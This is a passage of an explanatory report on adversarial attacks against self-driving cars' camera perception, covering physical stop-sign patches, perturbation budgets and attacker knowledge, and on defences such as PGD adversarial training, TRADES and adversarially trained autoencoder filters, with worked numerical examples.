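# Adversarial Training for Autonomous Driving Perception: Robustness Gains and Training Costs

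## What attacks does a self-driving car's vision face, and what counts as robustness?

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks harder to fool. Developers alter training inputs so that the network gets them wrong, train it to answer correctly, and make new alterations as the network changes. The method addresses a weakness that became widely known in 2013, when researchers showed that alterations too small for a person to notice could change an image classifier's answer. This weakness has physical consequences in a self-driving car, because the car steers and brakes using information that neural networks extract from camera images.

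Engineers call this step perception, and it covers several tasks. For a stop sign at a crossroads, a sign classifier receives a cropped picture of the sign and labels it. An object detector receives the whole camera frame and has to find the sign, draw a box around it, label the box and attach a confidence score. Segmentation assigns every pixel to a class, such as road or pavement, and depth estimation supplies the distance to the sign. Shafiee, Jeddi and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Perception Models and Robust Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe how the results pass through motion planning and decision-making to the controls. They also describe end-to-end systems such as PilotNet, a network that outputs a steering angle directly from camera images. Some makers rely very heavily on cameras. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri note in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*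 that Tesla deliberately leaves out radar and lidar (laser ranging).

### From a misread sign to a missed stop

In the best-known attack in this field, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017) stuck black and white strips resembling graffiti on a real stop sign. Their road-sign classifier classified the sign as "Speed Limit 45" in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the frames they filmed from a moving car. No car acted on those classifications, and a wrong label in one frame does not show that a car would run the sign.

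A tracker sits between the detector and the brakes and joins detections from successive frames into one lasting object. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, rebuilt this chain in a simulator, with a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and speed control from the driver-assistance system OpenPilot. They fed it detection rates measured outdoors on printed stop signs. The most effective published attack hid the sign in 71% of frames, but at 25, 30 and 35 mph the car never passed the stop line under any attack, because it still detected the sign in time to brake. One attack cut the detection rate at 20 to 25 m from 80% to 38%, but the rate was still 90% between 15 and 20 m, and the car needs only about 15 m to brake from 30 mph. When the researchers designed the attack around braking distances and the apparent size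 of the sign, the violation rate rose by around 70%.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found that commercial cars commonly store a detected sign until they have passed it, so an attacker has to hide the sign throughout the approach. If an attack has an independent 90% chance of hiding the sign in each frame, it has only a 12% chance of hiding it for twenty frames in a row. An attacker who wants a false sign to appear needs to succeed only once.

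*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) rejects the stop-sign scenario on different grounds, arguing that a safe car must already cope with signs that have blown over or gone missing and with detectors that overlook some unaltered signs. That is a fair point about a single missed sign, but it has less force when the error makes the car perceive a hazard that isn't there. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), a pattern painted on another vehicle shifts that vehicle's detected position, so the victim car's tracker and planner treat it as cutting in, and the victim car brakes. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that a checkerboard-like projection on the back of a vehicle made part of it seem closer to a stereo camera, enough to trigger braking.

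Adding sensors does not guarantee robustness. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) blurred or distorted only the camera images in five camera-radar systems, and both detection and distance estimates became much worse.

### How much may the attacker change?

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) defines adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a machine-learning system produce errors. An untargeted attack on a stop sign aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a specific one, such as "Speed Limit 45". The definition needs to limit how much the attacker can change the input, because otherwise the attacker could paste a picture of a speed-limit sign over the stop sign, and the classifier would be right to report a speed-limit sign.

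That limit is the perturbation budget, written ε. If δ is the list of changes to all the numbers in an image, researchers usually measure its size in one of two ways:

- L-infinity norm: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, the largest change to any single number.
- L2 norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²), the straight-line distance between the old image and the new one.

An attack stays within budget if the chosen norm is at most ε.

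A digital image normally stores each pixel as three brightness values from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Suppose a pixel on the face of the stop sign has the values 200, 30 and 40. Under an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the attacker can move the first anywhere from 192 to 208, the second from 22 to 38 and the third from 32 to 48. Few people would notice a change this small, about 3% of the range in either direction. But the attacker can change every pixel at once and choose the direction separately for each value, and a 640-by-640 frame has 1.2 million values. FGSM and PGD, the standard attack algorithms, use the network's gradients to choose these changes.

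An L2 budget limits the total size of the change to an image and lets the attacker choose how to distribute it. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, uses budgets of 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of colour images 32 pixels square, and an L-infinity budget of 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. An L2 change of 0.5 can shift all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 2.3/255 each, or a single value by half the brightness range. A full camera frame has many more values, so the same L2 budget spread evenly would change each one by much less.

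These budgets are conventions, and people dispute them. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calls the 8/255 setting unrealistically strong, because even simple detection algorithms catch nearly all the images that the leaderboard's standard attack produces. Carlini and colleagues also concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, but they defend using them because a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. A model that passes at 8/255 has met a minimum standard and may still fail against those attackers.

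### Altered pixels and printed patches

An attacker who wants to change every pixel of a frame has to get between the camera and the neural network. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) assumes the attacker has already done this by breaking into the car's software. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, list an attack that intercepts camera data before the operating system processes it. Both attacks require a serious breach, and an intruder with that much access may have easier ways to cause harm.

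Attacks on a physical stop sign face constraints that digital attacks do not. Eykholt and colleagues explain that a camera may not register very faint changes, that printers reproduce colours imperfectly, that distance, angle and light vary as the car approaches, and that the attacker cannot control the background. Physical attacks therefore use visible changes confined to a masked area of the sign, where the pattern can take any printable colour. To keep the pattern effective as the car approaches, the attacker optimises it over many photographs and simulated views at once. The pixels of the resulting adversarial patch can differ from the original sign by far more than 8/255. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which presents a defence for object detectors in cars, excludes digital tampering and covers only patterns that an attacker attaches to an object, projects onto it or places near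 it. Adversarial training typically uses small L-infinity changes, so its value against stickers needs separate testing.

### What the attacker knows

A defender can retrain the network that reads the sign, or leave it unchanged and put a filter in front of it. The filter is often an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. Its first half, the encoder, compresses the image into a much smaller set of numbers, the bottleneck, and its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the image from them. The rebuilt image loses whatever information the bottleneck can't hold. Ideally, this removes the attacker's change and keeps the stop sign, but it tends to remove fine detail too. Li, Tian and colleagues note in *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders* (2019) that the resulting blur lowers the classifier's accuracy on harmless images. They instead use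 a U-Net, an autoencoder with direct connections from encoder layers to the matching decoder layers, which carry detail around the bottleneck.

With a filter in place there are two networks to know about, and the definitions of the attackers follow from that.

| Attacker | Knowledge | How the attacker alters the stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The detector and the filter, including all weights | Computes the change through both networks together |
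| Oblivious | The detector's weights, but not that a filter exists | Computes the change on the detector alone |
| Black-box | The weights of neither | Queries the system, or works on a substitute model |

These definitions come from Li and colleagues, who complain that many papers label oblivious results white-box. *Keep It Real* (2025) uses "black-box" for an attacker who does not know that the defence exists, which is the oblivious attacker defined here. The difference matters a great deal for filters. Carlini and colleagues regard success against an attacker unaware of the defence as a bare minimum that does not show how the defence would fare against further attacks.

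Black-box attacks come in two forms. In a transfer attack, the attacker designs the altered sign to fool a substitute model, perhaps a public detector, and relies on the target to make the same mistake. In a query attack, the attacker submits many versions of the image and learns from the outputs. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, distinguish score-based attacks, where the system returns its confidence, from decision-based ones, where it returns only the label. If a small change lowers the confidence in "stop" from 0.97 to 0.95, a score-based attacker keeps the change and tries another, whereas a decision-based attacker sees no difference until the label changes.

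Shafiee and colleagues consider black-box attacks more applicable in practice, since outsiders generally have no access to the system. Wang and colleagues chose transfer attacks as the most realistic threat for their tests on commercial cars, but 28 of the 30 combinations of sign, attack, substitute model and car had no effect. Querying a passing car is harder still. *AD²* (2026) assumes that the attacker cannot query the target at all, and in *Beyond Crash* (2026) the attacker infers the likely driving model from the make and model of the victim's car, without seeing its live outputs.

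Anyone can buy a car and take it apart. The Chaos Computer Club conference talk *Back in the Driver's Seat* describes how researchers gained full control of Tesla's Autopilot computer by briefly disturbing its supply voltage, and extracted code and user data. The security they broke also protects the machine-learning models. *BarraCUDA*, by Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, shows that the kind of graphics processor that runs neural networks inside devices leaks the networks' weights. Attackers may not need to extract anything when the software is open source, as Apollo and OpenPilot are.

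White-box access is thus hard to get but realistic, and an attacker who gets it once can use it against every car that runs the same weights. A car's owner can also run query attacks on a bench, away from traffic. The oblivious attacker is the least plausible, because whoever copies the detector from a car's computer will probably find the filter next to it. Security engineers generally follow Kerckhoffs' principle and assume that the adversary knows the design.

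### How researchers keep score

The basic scores for classifiers are clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images they classify correctly, and robust accuracy, the share they classify correctly under every change within the budget. Testers can't check every change, so they run an attack and count the images the classifier still gets right. The published figure is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack could lower it. The model at the top of the RobustBench list for CIFAR-10 in 2021 had a clean accuracy of 92.2% and a robust accuracy of 66.6% at 8/255.

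Testers use different denominators for attack success rate, so it does not always equal 100% minus robust accuracy. Suppose a classifier recognises 950 of 1,000 stop signs, and still recognises 500 after an attack. Its robust accuracy is 50%. The attack success rate is 47% if the tester counts only the 950 signs the classifier recognised before the attack, and 50% if the tester counts all 1,000.

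Detectors need a different measure because they must also locate the object. A detection counts as correct if the label is right and the predicted box overlaps the true one sufficiently. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision summarizes this trade-off for one class of object, and mAP is the mean over all classes. Averaging over classes can hide an attack on a single class. On COCO, a common dataset with 80 classes, if average precision for stop signs falls from 0.7 to zero, mAP drops by less than 0.01.

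Work on patches therefore tends to report attack success per frame. Wu and colleagues count a frame as a success for the attacker if the detector misses the sign, mislabels it or places its box badly. The success rate again depends on the confidence threshold. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026), raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.7 increased attack success against the detector YOLO11s from 67% to 84%. For another detector, GDINO-Tiny, raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 increased attack success from 4.5% to 81%. *Physical AI* (2026) warns against comparing success rates across different attackers or goals. None of these scores measures what the car does. To measure that, researchers use outcomes such as the share of runs that end with the car beyond the stop line.

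## How does Madry-style adversarial training work?

In ordinary training, developers feed labelled images to a network and adjust its weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. For classifiers, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. If the network assigns a probability of 0.97 to the correct label for a picture of a stop sign, the loss is 0.03, and if it assigns 0.1, the loss is 2.3. This training doesn't directly lower the loss on slightly altered copies of the training images, which are the kind of input an attacker supplies.

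Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the perturbation budget. Their objective is:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

- θ stands for the network's weights.
- x is an image and y its correct label.
- δ is the attacker's change to the image, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. For an L-infinity budget, S holds every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.
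- L is the loss.
- E is the average over all the images the network might meet. Developers estimate it from the training set.

In the inner part, the attacker finds the change in the set S that raises the loss most for fixed weights. The developer then chooses weights that minimize the average of these worst losses, which is the outer part. If the worst loss on an image is low enough, no change in S can mislead the network about that image. This guarantee covers only changes in S, and it depends on finding the true maximum, which is hard to confirm for a deep network.

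### FGSM and PGD

Both standard attacks climb the loss using its gradient with respect to the image, written ∇ₓL. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each brightness value increases, and one backward pass through the network computes the whole list. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced FGSM in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It keeps only the signs:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

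Every value with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by the full ε. PGD takes a smaller step, α, and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here t is the step number and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget back to the budget's nearest edge. The stop-sign pixel has a red value of 200 and a budget of 8. If PGD has reached 207 and adds a step of 2, the value becomes 209 and the projection returns it to 208.

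A linear classifier with two inputs is small enough to attack by hand. Let its weights be w = (2, −1), the input x = (0.6, 0.3) and the correct label +1. The score is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.9. Because the label is +1, the score is also the margin, which measures how far the score is on the correct side of zero. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), is 0.341. If the attacker can change each input by at most ε = 0.1, they lower the first input, because its weight is positive, and raise the second, because its weight is negative. The input becomes (0.5, 0.4), the margin falls to 0.6 and the loss rises to 0.437. This attack always reduces the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.1 × 3, and no other change within the limit reduces it more. FGSM therefore finds the exact maximum loss for a linear classifier in one step.

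That sum explains why tiny changes to an image can do so much damage. Suppose a linear classifier takes a greyscale picture with a million pixels, scaled from 0 to 1, and each weight is either 0.0001 or −0.0001. Turning one pixel from black to white moves the score by only 0.0001. But an attacker who shifts every pixel by 8/255 in the harmful direction moves it by 8/255 × 0.0001 × 1,000,000, or about 3.1, enough to turn a confident score of 2 into −1.1. Random noise of the same size per pixel would typically move the score by about 0.003, because the changes mostly cancel.

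Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks also fail because they behave too linearly. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of its FGSM examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this explanation. It reports that networks are significantly less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random direction, and that an image and its FGSM copy do not lie in the same linear region. Small effects can still add up without exact linearity, but this nonlinearity is a good reason to recompute the gradient after every small step.

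### The training loop

Adversarial training alternates between the attack and the weight update:

1. Take a batch of labelled images and move each one to a random point within its budget.
2. Hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to each image, and take a step of size α.
3. Project each image back into its budget. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken K steps.
4. Give the network the altered images with their original labels, compute the gradient with respect to the weights, and make an ordinary weight update.
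5. Go on to the next batch and attack the updated network.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used K = 7 steps of size α = 2/255, with ε = 8/255. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they used 40 steps of size 0.01 and an ε of 0.3, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. They saw no benefit in restarting the attack several times per batch, since each image gets a new random start every epoch. The K steps account for most of the extra computation.

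In the two-input example, the attack has produced (0.5, 0.4) and a loss of 0.437. The gradient of that loss with respect to the weights is (−0.177, −0.142), so an update with a learning rate of 1 gives new weights of about (2.177, −0.858). The best available attack against these weights leaves a margin of 0.745 and a loss of 0.388, so one update has lowered the worst-case loss.

### Why the update treats the altered image as fixed

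It isn't obvious that this should work. When the weights change, the worst change to the image may move as well, yet the update ignores that movement. The justification is Danskin's theorem. Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one image, that is, the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over S. If the loss is smooth in the weights and a single change δ* attains the maximum, then

∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

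The gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the ordinary weight gradient computed at the worst-case image. Because δ* already maximizes the loss, the slight shift in δ* after a small weight update affects the loss far less than the update itself does.

Deep networks don't fully meet these conditions. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that common network components make the loss non-differentiable at some points, but expect training to almost never land exactly on one. The more serious problem is that PGD finds local maxima. They argue that the update still makes progress against an attacker confined to the region where the change PGD found raises the loss most, but this argument doesn't cover worse changes elsewhere in S.

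*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the update can point the wrong way if PGD stops well short of the maximum, and adds that practitioners commonly stop the attack early. The update can also be too small to help. If PGD returns a change the network already handles with a loss of 0.01, the gradient there is usually close to zero, and the network learns nothing about another change that would produce a loss of 3. In an extreme case reported by Mądry and colleagues, a wide CIFAR-10 network trained with one-step FGSM scored 95.1% against FGSM and 0.0% against PGD. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) proves that training with approximate maxima is still guaranteed to converge under certain assumptions, provided that the attack meets a set standard of quality.

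Even when the inner maximum is found exactly, a training step computed from it can raise the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, give a counterexample to the corollary that Mądry and colleagues drew from Danskin's theorem. The problem can occur when several input changes tie for the highest loss. Suppose two changes tie, and small adjustments a and b to two weights change their losses by a + 3b and a − 3b. An update computed from the first sets a = −t and b = −3t for some small t. The first loss falls by 10t, but the second rises by 8t, so the worst-case loss increases however small the learning rate, even though lowering a alone would have reduced both losses.

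*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that alternating between the best attack and the best response to it may never converge, even for a linear classifier in a simple statistical model.

The case for the method is mainly experimental. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The maxima it reached lay far apart, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD, though they conceded that isolated, much higher maxima could exist. The worst-case loss also fell steadily during training. Latorre and colleagues' corrected method raised robustness faster early in training on some networks. However, they report that plain PGD training still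 works better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, both very common, and that current theory cannot explain why.

### The results of 2017

Mądry and colleagues tested their networks with white-box attacks and with examples transferred from a second network of the same design, trained the same way from a different random start.

| Attack | Accuracy on MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
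|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| White-box FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Strongest white-box PGD | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| Strongest transfer from the second network | 95.7% | 64.2% |

With ordinary training, the same wide CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 95.2% on clean images and 3.5% against 20-step PGD. Adversarial training raised the second figure to 45.8%, a large gain at the time, although Madry et al. called the result "still far from satisfactory". The best model on the RobustBench leaderboard has since reached 75.3%, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026).

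Accuracy against transferred attacks depends heavily on the substitute network used to create them. When the substitute had ordinary training, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 86.0% accuracy against transferred PGD examples, almost its accuracy on clean images. Its accuracy fell to 64.2% when the substitute was also adversarially trained. A black-box test with an ordinary substitute can therefore overstate a defence's robustness.

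The MNIST figures are a poor guide to camera images. Mądry and colleagues found that the network used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, each of which had become a brightness threshold. Changing a pixel does not affect such a filter if the pixel stays below the threshold. This suits digits that are mostly pure black or white, but a road scene is full of intermediate shades. Accuracy also dropped sharply soon after ε passed the 0.3 used in training.

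### Why larger networks do better

A simple decision boundary can sometimes separate the training images. Adversarial training under an L-infinity budget requires the boundary to separate small boxes instead, each containing every permitted alteration of one image. This can require a much more complicated boundary, and therefore a network with more capacity.

Mądry and colleagues found that the smallest MNIST networks, which ordinary training could make accurate, gave every image the same label after PGD training. On CIFAR-10, they compared a standard network with a version whose layers were ten times as wide. The wider network's clean accuracy was 2.5 points higher after ordinary training (95.2% against 92.7%) and 7.9 points higher after PGD training (87.3% against 79.4%). Its robust accuracy against 20-step PGD was only 2.1 points higher, at 45.8%. In this comparison, the extra capacity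 mostly recovered clean accuracy lost to PGD training. Perception networks that have to run in real time on a car's computer may have little capacity to spare.

### Why clean accuracy usually falls

PGD training lowered even the wide network's clean accuracy by 7.9 points. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that some loss may be unavoidable, because the most accurate classifier and the most robust one can rely on different features of the data.

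They prove this for an artificial task with two labels, +1 and −1. One strong feature, also +1 or −1, matches the label 95% of the time. Each of a large number d of weak features equals the label times a small amount η, plus random noise of standard deviation 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, any one weak feature is almost useless, but their average gives the right label more than 99% of the time, so ordinary training relies on them. An attacker who can change each feature by up to ε = 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.03 in the label's direction to 0.03 in the opposite direction. The average then gives the wrong label more than 99% of the time, while the strong feature barely changes.

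This implies that a classifier with clean error rate e has a robust accuracy of at most 19e, where 19 is 0.95/0.05. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. More training data doesn't help, because the conflict between clean and robust accuracy is part of the task.

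The expected pattern also appeared on CIFAR-10, although real images need not behave like this. Clean accuracy fell from 92.2% with ordinary training to 89.6% after adversarial training at 2/255, 86.5% at 4/255 and 79.6% at 8/255. Mixing unaltered images into each batch at 8/255 raised clean accuracy to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned the choice into a setting that developers can adjust. They split robust error into two parts:

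robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is 100% minus clean accuracy. Boundary error is the share of images that the classifier gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an allowed change to push them across. If a classifier recognises 950 of 1,000 stop signs before an attack and 500 after it, the natural error is 5% and the boundary error 45%. Their training method, TRADES, has a term for each:

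min over θ of E [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the network's output for the unaltered image and x′ is any image within the budget around x. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second penalises the network when its output changes under attack, whether or not the original answer was correct, so it needs no label. The weight 1/λ sets the balance between the two terms. The attack has to start from x plus a little random noise, because at x′ = x the two outputs agree and the gradient is zero.

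On a small CIFAR-10 network, raising 1/λ in TRADES from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising it to 5 brought robust accuracy to 50.6% and clean accuracy to 81.7%. On a larger network, TRADES with 1/λ = 6 had 56.6% robust accuracy against 20-step PGD and 84.9% clean accuracy, compared with 47.0% and 87.3% for Mądry and colleagues' model. With 1/λ = 1, TRADES beat that model on both measures, at 49.1% and 88.6%, so the 2017 recipe had evidently not reached the best available tradeoff.

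Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, doubt that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is inherent in real images. They reason that human vision is already both accurate and robust, since people can't see the adversarial changes. They attribute the conflict to limited data. Fitting a flexible model to altered copies of a few images can distort its predictions where it has seen no examples, even if every label is correct. On CIFAR-10, they found that the gap in clean error between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as the training set grew.

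The appeal to human vision is weaker than it seems at 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best model. Using answers from three team members and GPT-4, they judged that 727 no longer fitted their original labels, and they estimated human accuracy on the full attacked test set at about 90%. The panel was very small and the images were low-resolution, but the result suggests that S sometimes contains images whose correct label has changed.

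Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training images were scarce, most clearly on MNIST, but reduced it when they were plentiful. However, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that even in a simple setting, robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the algorithm. The extra examples don't need human labels. Raghunathan and colleagues tested robust self-training, in which an ordinarily trained model's predictions on unlabelled images help train the robust model. It improved both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training at every training-set size they tried, with the largest gains where labelled data was scarcest. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 500 million samples, mostly synthetic, and reached 93.7% clean and 73.7% robust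 accuracy. Both figures are far above the 2017 results, though their network was also much larger.

A recent proof supports the view that flexible models need not give up much accuracy to become robust. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) show that in two-class problems, with no limit on the classifier's complexity, the robust classifier's boundary lies within a distance of order √ε of the most accurate possible classifier's boundary, or of order ε if the latter is regular enough. The number of extra mistakes also depends on how many images lie between the two boundaries.

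In practice, robust models still have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones. Bunzel compared RobustBench models with ordinary models of the same or a closely related design and found an average gap of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255.

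## How can an autoencoder filter be adversarially trained?

Madry-style training builds robustness into the weights of one network, so a carmaker that replaces its sign classifier has to run the whole attack-and-update loop again. A carmaker that buys the classifier from a supplier may have no right to change it. *Towards Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defenses using Adversarially Trained Autoencoders* (Vaishnavi, Eykholt and colleagues, 2019) cites a count in which 2,200 of 16,167 active machine-learning projects on GitHub in 2016 reused one of five ready-made models. The paper's method, Adversarially-Trained Autoencoder Augmentation (AAA), and AdvAE (Li and colleagues, 2019) both leave the classifier unchanged and use the loop to train an autoencoder filter in front of it.

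Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) had already trained U-Net filters for ImageNet classifiers in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, and won a defence contest with 107 teams. But they prepared the attacked training images beforehand, using classifiers without a filter, so the filter learned to undo a fixed set of changes. Athalye and Carlini then broke the defence by running PGD through the filter and classifier together, with a 100% success rate according to Vaishnavi and colleagues.

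Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, tested how much of the filters' weakness came from training on fixed examples. They retrained two older filters with the original losses and changed only the training images, which they computed against the whole pipeline. White-box robustness rose significantly. However, the classifiers had already been adversarially trained, and they were still more robust without a filter.

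### One training step

Write F for the protected model and G for the filter, so that the system's answer for an image x is F(G(x)). F's weights stay frozen, and training changes only the filter's weights, φ. Both designs start from Mądry and colleagues' objective with the filter inserted:

min over φ of E [ max over δ in S of L(F(G(x + δ)), y) ]

A training step runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled images and run PGD on the whole pipeline. Each gradient runs from the loss back through F and then through G to the pixels that the attacker controls.
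2. Pass the attacked images through G and F, and compute the loss against the original labels.
3. Carry the gradient back through F without altering F. At F's input, the gradient has one entry for each value in the filtered image, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises with that value.
4. Carry the gradient on through G to the weights φ, and update them.

For the next batch, the developer computes a new attack on the updated filter. F never changes, but the developer needs its weights for steps 1 and 3. On CIFAR-10, both papers used ten PGD steps of 2/255 with a total perturbation limit of 8/255. Their frozen classifiers had only ordinary training.

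The two-input linear classifier with weights (2, −1) can serve as F here. The filter multiplies the first input by a and the second by b, starting from a = b = 1, which leaves the inputs unchanged. The worst attack on x = (0.6, 0.3) is again (0.5, 0.4), with a loss of 0.437. The gradient at the filter's output is (−0.709, 0.354), and multiplying it by the attacked inputs gives gradients of −0.354 for a and 0.142 for b. An update with a learning rate of 1 sets a to 1.354 and b to 0.858. This reduces the worst-case loss to 0.310 without changing the classifier.

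Freezing F lowers clean accuracy. Cann, Colbert and Amer (2022), in *Robust Transferable Feature Extractors*, trained U-Net filters on CIFAR-10 and reached 75.9% clean accuracy with a frozen classifier, against 83.9% when they trained the filter and the classifier together. But when they placed the jointly trained filter in front of another classifier with ordinary training, robust accuracy was only 0.4% at 8/255, compared with 37.7% for the filter trained with a frozen classifier. Clean accuracy with the jointly trained filter was 94.2%, about what such a classifier scores with no filter, so the filter probably altered the images very little and the robustness was in the classifier it was trained with.

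Later methods differ in whether they also train the classifier. *DBLP* (2025) describes filters built from generative models, which don't require retraining the classifier, whereas *PurSAMERE* (2026) trains it on filtered images.

### Keeping the output recognisable

The small example also shows what the objective leaves out. After the update, the filter turns the unaltered input (0.6, 0.3) into (0.813, 0.257). It lowers the loss by exaggerating whatever F responds to, and nothing in the objective keeps its output close to the original image. AdvAE and AAA each add a term for this, with a weight λ:

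| | AdvAE | AAA |
|---|---|---|
| Extra term | λ · D(G(x), x) | λ · ‖G(x + δ) − x‖² |
| Input to the filter | The clean image | The attacked image |
| Measure of difference | Cross-entropy between pixel values | Squared error |
| Main purpose | Clean accuracy | Use with unfamiliar classifiers |
| Where the published results use it | CIFAR-10 | MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) |

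AdvAE's term penalises any change the filter makes to a clean image, while AAA's penalises the difference between the filter's output for an attacked image and the clean original. With squared error for both, the untrained filter in the example scores 0 on AdvAE's term, because it changes nothing, and 0.020 on AAA's, because the attacker's change passes through. The update raises AdvAE's term to 0.047 and lowers AAA's to 0.008, so AdvAE's term would have opposed the update and AAA's would have reinforced it. The two papers used their terms on different datasets, so their results can't show which term is better.

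Li and colleagues added their term because training on the attack loss alone could lower clean accuracy. They saw no need for the term on MNIST, so they set its weight λ to 0. On CIFAR-10 they set λ to 1, but the filter still reduced clean accuracy from 89.2% to 63.5%.

Without the extra term, Vaishnavi and colleagues' filter produced images that a person could not recognise. The classifiers used in its training classified these images well, but a classifier not used in training got only 28.8% of unattacked MNIST digits right, compared with 98.1% when training included the term. They speculate that the filter had learned an abstract code that suited only the classifiers it was trained with.

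This collapse doesn't always happen. Li and colleagues also trained their MNIST filter without a reconstruction term, using a single convolutional network, and a fully connected network placed behind the filter still had 79.7% accuracy on clean images. Other results on pixel terms conflict too. Zhou and colleagues found that removing their pixel term mainly hurt transfer to other classifiers, while Cann and colleagues tried several pixel terms and saw no effect. The main loss may explain the difference. Cann and colleagues compared all of F's output scores for the filtered, attacked image with its scores for the clean one, which constrains the filter more than a single label does.

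A pixel-restoration loss can't replace the attack loss either. Liao and colleagues trained a U-Net purely to minimise pixel error. It removed much of the attacker's change, but the classifier amplified the remainder from layer to layer until the disturbance at the top layer was close to that of the original attack. Their better filter, trained to match the classifier's outputs, produced images with more pixel noise than the attacked ones. In *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020), filters trained through a classifier also left odd artefacts but protected it better than filters trained on pixel error. Such artefacts do little harm if only F uses the image, but in a car, several networks may use the same frame.

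### Bottlenecks, blur and U-Net

A narrow bottleneck discards detail that the decoder then has to estimate. Suppose a pixel has the value 100 in half of the training images that share a compressed code, and 200 in the other half. The decoder produces the same output for both groups, and the value with the smallest average squared error is 150, which is wrong for every image. This averaging causes blur along the edge of a letter on a sign.

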